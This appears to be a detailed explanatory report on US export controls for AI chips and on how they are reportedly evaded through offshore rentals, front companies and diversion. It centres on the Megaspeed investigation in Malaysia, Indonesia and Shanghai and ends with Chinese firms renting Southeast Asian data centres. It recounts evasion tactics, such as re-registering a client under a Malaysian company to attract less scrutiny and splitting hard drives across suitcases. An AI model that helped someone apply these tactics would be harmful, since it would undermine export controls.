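# Offshore data centres, container modules and front companies as routes around AI chip controls

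## What the chip controls cover and how compute can be used from abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the restrictions several times, partly because export controls apply to goods, and chips can be used remotely over a network. A customer in one country can use chips in another without owning them. A company can also buy chips in its own name for an undisclosed user, or send them on to China after delivery. Most of the documented cases involve Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. There is much less evidence for two other possible routes, data centres built in shipping containers and data centres that a foreign state finances with development loans.

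### Chips, clusters and distance

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would supply it. According to Nvidia, one H100 draws up to 700 watts.

Accelerators are usually used in groups. A server is a single computer, and a typical H100 server holds four or eight of the chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is a cabinet that holds several servers. A cluster is a group of racks, joined by a fast network, in which hundreds or thousands of accelerators work on one job. Eight H100s at full power need 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server, so an AI data centre needs far more power and cooling than a building of the same size that stores web pages.

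Training depends heavily on the speed of that internal network but very little on how far away the developer is. To train a model, a developer copies the training data and a program to the cluster. The accelerators then work through the data for days or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They exchange intermediate results constantly, but that traffic stays inside the building. The developer sends instructions, monitors progress and ends up with a file of weights, which they can download over the internet or leave on the cluster to run the model for users. An engineer in Shanghai can do all of this on a cluster in Malaysia.

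Cloud companies routinely rent out computers in this way. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, judges rented capacity more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis. The exceptions are uses such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which need the chip to be physically present.

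### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, created control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China. It also covered chips made outside the United States. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the US government claims jurisdiction over certain foreign goods made with US technology, even if they never enter the country.

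A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described two weaknesses in the controls. Some chips that the first rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. According to press reports that the bureau considered credible, Chinese companies were also buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

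The October 2023 rule covered more chips, more countries and more companies. The wider list included most countries that raise US concerns about national security or missile proliferation, as well as those under a US arms embargo. BIS calls the embargoed countries, which include China, Country Group D:5. It would presume refusal of licences for D:5 countries and Macau, and generally presume approval for the others unless the buyer was a company from China or another D:5 country. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list. An exporter could send H100 servers to a Malaysian company without a licence, provided the company was not a front for a restricted buyer.

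That proviso comes from the headquarters test, the part of the 2023 rule that matters most for offshore data centres. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they are going to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore treated as Chinese. BIS explained that without such a test, Chinese companies could set up cloud services or servers abroad and continue training their models there.

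In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs may still break the rule. Morgan Lewis points to a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty for violations based on "reason to know", the first BIS settlement of that kind.

The Entity List is a BIS list of named companies and bodies that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Liability is strict, so a seller who ships these goods to a listed company without a licence breaks the rule even if it does so unknowingly. But a listed company can act through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, and China responded with export limits on rare earths. After the two governments reached a truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended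 the subsidiary rule for a year. The suspension runs to 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolongs it.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula in the 2023 rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts this step as two operations. Datasheets already include the doubling, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet's figure by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

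NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, but the rule allows only the figure without it. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the numbers are half as large without sparsity, so the 8-bit calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the listed figure is 1,979, half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 at which a data-centre chip falls under the strictest controls.

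A threshold on TPP alone would be easy to get around, since buyers could use three chips of 1,600 TPP in place of one of 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under the same strict controls if its density is 5.92 or more. BIS put weaker data-centre chips in a lower tier, and exporters could send these chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

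### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last attempt was much broader. In January 2025 BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have put nearly every country under some kind of limit. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND described its terms at the time on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The United States and 18 allies could get chips freely, while arms-embargoed countries were barred from getting any. In all other countries, a buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents (some 27 million TPP) under a light procedure. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. Companies that wanted more could apply for trusted status if they accepted security measures, regular accounting for their chips and possible inspections.

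It is less clear how far the rule would have limited remote use. Heim said on the podcast that it did not cover Chinese customers who log in to data centres in places like Malaysia, whereas Tan credits it with "some limited steps" against cloud access. The rule never came into operation, so its effect was never tested. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it in the same rule that first restricted remote access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

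In May 2025 BIS published warning signs for exporters, which Morgan Lewis summarises. An exporter should be suspicious if it cannot find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, if nobody will give the final delivery address, or if the data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the servers it is ordering. Another warning sign is a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese.

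Policy on direct sales, meanwhile, has loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. One condition is that recipients screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Why renting stayed open

None of the rules issued up to May 2025 settled whether a Chinese company could rent the use of chips it could not buy. The starting point was a letter from January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered a company that had asked whether the export rules covered cloud computing. BIS replied that the rules do not apply to providing computing capacity, because this is a service and the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore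 need not ask about the customer's nationality. BIS made an exception for a provider who knows that the work will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities. It gave much the same advice about cloud software in 2014.

Lawyers and cloud companies relied on that reading for years. In October 2023 BIS asked the public what it should do about customers who rent capacity to develop large AI models, but no rule followed at the time. Tan notes that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its export licences but generally did not. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act that would have given BIS explicit authority over rentals, but the bill never became law. Renting continued openly. On the ChinaTalk podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

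Tan's description of such arrangements as of May 2026, "perfectly legal", is slightly too strong, though it fairly summarises how most people understood the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the position "less settled". According to the law firm, BIS maintains that the headquarters test already covered exports made on behalf of a Chinese company, including exports to a data centre where one such company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If that reading is right, a cluster that a Malaysian operator built for a single Chinese tenant could have needed a licence all along, while a cluster with many small Chinese tenants did not.

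### Rental, front purchase and diversion

Chinese companies' offshore use of Nvidia chips involves at least three different arrangements, and the law treats each differently. News reports often describe them all as smuggling or as a loophole.

In a lawful rental, a company with no Chinese parent buys the servers, installs them outside China and sells time on them. The contract can openly name the Chinese customer. Before November 2026, the main legal risks came from BIS's "more than half" reading and the older bans on helping weapons or military-intelligence projects. Even a customer on the Entity List was not clearly barred from renting, since the list restricts who can receive goods.

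A front company may put identical servers in the same building, but it buys them for a Chinese company that the seller never sees. The headquarters test applies to such a purchase, and so does the Entity List if the hidden company is on it. The sale can be a violation even if the chips never go near China. Violations are hard to prove because investigators have to show who is behind the buyer and, under the headquarters test, what the exporter knew or should have suspected. The test also depends on the buyer's ultimate parent *company*, and it is unclear how it applies to a firm that is owned on paper by a private individual but gets its money from a Chinese customer. BIS itself asked for comments in 2023 on how to define that term and on whether exporters could get the information they would need.

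Diversion means that goods go to a buyer or country other than the one declared, in these cases China. The original October 2022 rule already covers this. Sending a controlled chip from Malaysia to China requires a US licence, just as shipping it from California does. Morgan Lewis lists such item-based controls among those that apply regardless of what the sender knows. General Prohibition 10 extends liability to people who finance, transport, store, service or use a chip when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. It also covers purchases through front companies, so a bank or data-centre landlord that knows of a violation can be liable without having exported anything.

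A single site can combine all three. A company with a disputed owner might buy servers, rent most of them to Chinese customers and lose track of the rest. Evidence of one proves little about the others. For example, a rental contract with a Chinese firm does not show that chips moved to China, nor does a missing server show who owned the company.

### The arguments over the controls

BIS justifies the controls on military grounds, arguing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, speed up military planning and support surveillance. Supporters of limits on renting argue that it makes little difference to these risks who owns the chip, so it is inconsistent to ban buying chips but allow renting the same computing power. Tan sets out two further arguments for limiting rentals. The US can use export licences to bargain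 with China, but they are less useful for this if China can rent chips instead. Cheap access to US chips also helps Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that spent billions to get ahead.

The chip industry's main objection is financial. SIA (2024), the trade association for US chipmakers, told BIS that more than 80% of US semiconductor sales are overseas and that this income funds the research that keeps American companies ahead. But the figure covers every kind of chip, so it does not show how much the AI controls cost. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Nvidia and AMD objected to the Diffusion Rule because countries that cannot count on American chips will turn to Chinese ones. That would require China to have chips to sell, and Tan writes that Chinese suppliers face a severe shortage of AI chips for export.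 This makes the threat weak for now, but controls also give Beijing a reason to end the shortage faster.

Limits on renting compute would have drawbacks. Cloud companies would have to vet their customers, and shell companies make that difficult. US intelligence agencies might also lose some visibility, because they can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and a Chinese developer that rents from such a provider may be easier to watch than one with its own chips. Nobody outside government can say how valuable that is. This argument for allowing rentals applies mainly to American providers, and much less to a small operator in Jakarta.

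## Megaspeed and its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is the case in which renting chips, buying them through a front company and diverting them are hardest to tell apart. Within three years of its launch in 2023, it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its known business was renting out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, mainly to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and most people thought this was legal until November 2026. US investigators are instead examining whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice, which could make the sales to it illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, and whether it sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

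### From 7Road to Swiftdata

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* outlines its history from Singapore company records. It was set up in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, it was renamed Megaspeed and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November, a newly created Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner.

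According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, controlled Huang Le Limited in the British Virgin Islands. Swiftdata belongs to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner four days after Swiftdata took it over. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and one of the Malaysian ones, Speedmatrix, placed many of Megaspeed's largest equipment orders.

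On paper, Tan owns Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed, which owns Speedmatrix. No mainland Chinese company appears in that chain after March 2023. This fits Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

It is much less certain whether Tan is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns the company. The best evidence that someone else had control comes from the Singapore government. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but the Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when police investigated in 2025. Police also concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role. She therefore appears to have kept running the company after selling it, but this does not show that she still owned it or that anyone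 in China did.

Other signs are weaker. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's Singaporean director was based in Shanghai. When Straits Times reporters went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, studied the ownership and said only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Accounts of 7Road also differ. The New York Times wrote of ties to state-backed investors, while the Office of Senator Cotton (2025), in a letter citing that article, called 7Road "government-owned".

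### Who paid for the hardware

At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Its accounts, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*, show total assets rising from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion during 2024. Liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion, almost the full value of its assets. Revenue that year was $294 million.

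Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, and published the largest in *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals* (The Standard). The total is inflated because it includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Both entries amended an agreement that runs to March 2028.

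Those deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 modules with Blackwell chips, or $3.2 million each. The supplier was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. If the systems were the same type, Apex's deposit covered the full price of the hardware. Apex also agreed to pay $445 million for the use of 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200 chips, which are from the older Hopper generation. Megaspeed appears to have been buying hardware to order for one customer.

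In BIS's view, exporters already needed a licence when a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre. An operator that buys servers with a Chinese customer's deposit and rents them to that customer comes close to that description. But new cloud companies sometimes ask large customers for money up front, and the records are incomplete. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used the computers or whether anyone had obtained a US licence. The longer Reuters text in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts* adds that the records do not show hardware reaching China. Alibaba and Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters' questions.

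### Inspections and the end of Nvidia's sales

US officials inspected a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed in late 2024 and found Nvidia servers still in their crates, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Tom's Hardware takes the crates as a sign that Megaspeed may have planned to send the servers elsewhere, but the servers could equally have been waiting for racks and power.

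In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The suspected offence is false declaration, since Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

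Megaspeed bought most of its Nvidia processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start limiting sales to the region. Also in May, the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Alice Huang attended. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the US interest in her and the company through this inspection, and police interviewed her the same day.

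Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. According to Senator Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, and Tom's Hardware reports that it dropped plans for another $3.2 billion of systems. But customs data show a delivery of Blackwell chips in November 2025, and shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware into 2026. Megaspeed bought from server makers and other intermediaries, so a ban on Nvidia's own sales would not necessarily have stopped deliveries. It is unclear whether Nvidia also told these partners to stop supplying Megaspeed.

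Singapore's investigation has not led to any charges against Megaspeed so far. In February 2026 police and prosecutors concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The ministry partly blamed a lack of help from abroad. It had asked the US several times to get the American server maker Super Micro to cooperate, but says it received little help. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

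### The chips that Nvidia did not see

The main reason to suspect diversion is that customs records show Megaspeed importing far more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips than Nvidia reported in its data centres. According to the Malaysian and Indonesian records, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its launch and November 2025, and more than half of them, at least 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), another summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the inventory details Nvidia shared with US officials listed only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres.

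Bloomberg's *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* put the total gap between the chips that arrived and those Nvidia's staff saw in data centres at "tens of thousands". The Blackwell figures alone imply a gap of more than 60,000.

Nvidia responded that it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. It would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres. In mid-November 2025 the company said its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it made the weaker claim that it had identified "substantially" all of them.

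Storage could plausibly explain a large part of the gap. Megaspeed bought in a hurry to beat the Diffusion Rule, and it probably lacked the electricity to run all the chips. Even at the H100's 700 watts each, 136,000 chips would draw 95 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling, and Blackwells need more. Megaspeed's largest site by far had 68.4 megawatts set aside for it. The internal records include an agreement with the Malaysian company YTL for another 96 megawatts, but it dates only from May 2025, and a proposed 100-megawatt site was not due until 2026. But most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months by December 2025, which is a long time to leave such expensive equipment idle, especially when a customer has paid a deposit on it.

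Some chips may have been running at sites that Nvidia did not visit. The list of data centres that Nvidia gave to Washington differed from the one in Megaspeed's public account. The shortage of power limits how many chips this could explain, though. Tens of thousands of Blackwells would need a very large building, and its owner would have a lease and electricity bills as evidence.

The customs total could also be wrong, because such records can count a server twice if it moves between two countries. Megaspeed did sell equipment internally, including 200 H200 servers in one deal. But its own records suggest that 136,000 chips is about right. Four large orders for H100 and H200 servers total 6,516 machines, or about 52,000 chips if each held eight. The 1,055 systems in the two Apex entries would add about 76,000 if each was a rack of 72 chips, as the price suggests. These are orders and deposits,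 so some of the machines may never have arrived, but the sum of 128,000 is close to the customs figure.

Megaspeed might have resold equipment to another company in the region, though nobody has published evidence of it. The remaining possibility is diversion to China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no evidence that the company's hardware had left Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The trade ministry was more guarded, saying that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips and that Speedmatrix had "never been cleared", according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

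Checking serial numbers would distinguish between these explanations better than comparing more totals. The server makers know the serial number of each machine they sold, and an inspector could compare these with the numbers on every machine in Megaspeed's data centres and warehouses. Machines found in crates would support the storage explanation. If any machines were missing, resale contracts and Malaysian export permits, compulsory since July 2025, would show whether Megaspeed had moved them lawfully.

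CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported on 12 November that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls. Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, and it did not disclose how many GPUs it owns. A census would also be of little use without purchase records to compare it with.

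### The lost lease

Counting Megaspeed's chips became harder in early 2026. Its largest site was on a Malaysian campus belonging to Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns. In February, Bridge wrote to the banks behind a $2.8 billion loan that it had given all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed to Zenlayer, a cloud company in Los Angeles. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) cites people who knew of the letter, which gave no reason. Bridge was trying to borrow billions more at the time, and lenders want tenants who can be relied on to pay, so a tenant under US investigation was a problem even if the allegations were false.

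Nobody has said publicly where the servers went. Nvidia saw large numbers of them at the site in autumn 2025 and promised in December to visit again soon. It declined to say whether it had, or whether it knew that the tenant had changed. Megaspeed did not reply to questions.

### The Yangtze River Delta Project

In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed said its largest computing cluster was in a "specific area", without naming the country. It illustrated the cluster with a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai that local media say is designed for up to 800,000 servers. Alice Huang has ties to several companies that invested in the project.

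Bloomberg found restricted chips there in November 2026. Its report, carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, relies mainly on loan documents. A Chinese company that borrows against its equipment may have to describe the equipment in a filing, and three companies at the site had done so:

- Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack weighing more than 1,500 kilograms with 72 Blackwell chips in it, for a loan of 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank.
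- Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwells, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm that belongs to a local government agency. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips.
- Shanghai Longjie, which has the same parent company as Shuoyao, pledged servers with Hopper chips for a loan of 200 million yuan.

The filing for the GB300 rack included a serial number. Bloomberg entered it into a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte of Taiwan and gave a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72. This is good evidence that the rack exists and matches the borrower's description, because a serial number can be checked against the maker's own records.

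Gigabyte checked and said at a press conference on 30 November that it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It said the rack should never have reached Shanghai and that it could not explain how it got there. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack was shipped as a sample unit and that Gigabyte had the necessary export permits and a signed promise that the rack would not be diverted. The company would not name the customer. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that a Gigabyte unit had supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

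The rack went from Taiwan to Malaysia and then, by an unknown route, to Shanghai. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware, but there are connections between the companies. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". 7Road, Megaspeed's first parent, obtained 16.7% of Kezhan in February 2024, and the Chinese news outlet Caixin reports that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo company that owns the rest. If that is right, she had interests at both ends of a possible route, though this would not show that any hardware was sent along it.

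In May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia that may have contained Hopper servers. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis", the frames that hold the parts of a storage server, but gave the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which Bloomberg considered too much for a chassis and about right for a Hopper server. Megaspeed's records support this, since the company was paying Aivres about $244,000 for each H100 or H200 server. At the listed unit price, the shipment would have been about 42 servers. Bloomberg did not name the sender.

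All this is small compared with the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had raised money against up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it at the Shanghai site. At the prices Megaspeed paid, that would buy roughly 6,000 to 9,000 chips. The site may hold much more, because the records cover only equipment pledged for loans. But even if every pledged machine came from Megaspeed, the records could not account for tens of thousands of missing chips.

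### The blacklist and the Senate hearing

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, three other subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Alibaba's Apex. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, but it did not have to prove that any diversion had taken place. The Indonesian subsidiary is not among the seven entities listed.

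In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire points out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. That could be a serious omission, since servers for Megaspeed also came from Taiwanese makers. BIS disagrees, saying that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chips are made.

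Several politicians asked why the listing had taken so long. It came about two years after the US inquiry began and 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* reports that House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, while the administration was trying to avoid new tensions with Beijing, so a general pause may simply have delayed Megaspeed's listing.

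Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's AI chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms get around export controls. Singapore police said they were investigating whether it had broken local law. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

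Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said under oath that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any chips to China. *Warren Accuses Jensen Huang of Lying to Investors* (International Business Times) reports that he based this on Nvidia's site visits and its own investigation, which he said had found no evidence to support the concerns. He acknowledged that recent press reports raised further questions. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, cited the reports from Shanghai and accused him of lying when he said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, "unless he counted with his eyes closed" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those reports show that restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which contradicts any general claim that there was no diversion, but they do not show that the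 chips were Megaspeed's.

According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang said that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put the company on the no-sell list in June 2025. He could not recall when he heard about that decision, and said he had learned the details behind it only in the week of the hearing. Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed before it assured the public in November 2025 that Megaspeed's chips were all in place. The decision and the assurance do not necessarily conflict, since a seller may drop a customer as a precaution during an inquiry. Teter's reasons would help show whether the decision was only a precaution. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter.

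## Renting chips owned by local operators: Indosat, Aolani, Datasection and Moonshot

Nobody outside Megaspeed can say for certain who owns it, but in most other known rentals, a local company owns the chips and a well-known Chinese company uses them. The argument over these rentals is mainly about whether the rules should have allowed them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, in an article carried by the Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Two people with direct knowledge said such training had grown steadily since April of that year, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

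### Who buys the chips and who uses them

A rental often starts when a server maker or broker finds a Chinese company that wants computing power and introduces it to a local operator. The operator orders servers from the server maker, which gets its chips from Nvidia, and installs them in its own building or in leased space. The Chinese company then signs a contract to use the servers for several years, directly or through a subsidiary or intermediary. Its engineers usually log in from China. The operator owns the chips throughout and can rent them to someone else when the contract ends.

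Outside investors sometimes pay for the servers. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint described a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million after the fund's promoters told him to act before the rules tightened.

A seller could ship Nvidia servers without a licence to an operator with no Chinese parent, because the headquarters test did not apply to that operator. What the seller and operator knew about the operator's customer mattered mainly under a policy statement that BIS (2025) issued on 13 May 2025. Under that statement, an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a data-centre operator will use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China. An operator that already has the chips may need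 a licence before it lets such a company train models on them. Americans may also need permission to support or work on the training.

It is unclear how much these parties have to know. The statement begins by limiting the licence requirement to cases where they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but its descriptions of the exporter, the operator and the American worker mention only training for a Chinese company. Under a narrow reading, the statement allows a rental to a Chinese firm that makes financial software, while a broad reading could require a licence for training by any Chinese customer, since BIS had also determined that access to these chips could help Chinese military intelligence. Both readings cover only training, so an operator could let a Chinese company run a finished model for its users.

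The landlord has the least to check, because it is liable only if it knows of a violation. The Chinese customer doesn't buy or export anything. However, BIS warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models with possible military uses, even if they had broken no rule.

On the same day, BIS published warning signs for sellers in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Mondaq, the guidance also advises sellers to look more closely at any data centre with at least 10 megawatts for servers with advanced chips, since it could give a Chinese developer a large amount of computing power.

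### Hard drives in Malaysia

The Journal's article also describes a rental from the customer's side. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the Journal did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. That would be about 2,400 chips if each server held eight.

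The engineers had decided against sending the data over the internet because they thought it could take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days at a steady 100 megabits per second, but about a week at ten times that speed. Before the trip, the team spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program, since major changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. They split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

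The company had first used this data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using their chips. Late that year, the data centre's operator asked its client to work through a Malaysian company, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The client registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

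The change made little legal difference, because the headquarters test treats Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries of a Chinese company alike as Chinese. The client was also renting the servers, so it probably did not need a licence under either name, and hard drives full of its own data are not controlled chips. But an auditor who checked only the customer's name and address would now find a Malaysian company. This shows that at least one operator did not want its supplier to look closely at a rental that was probably lawful, but it does not prove that anyone broke the rules. Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

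### Indosat and INF Tech

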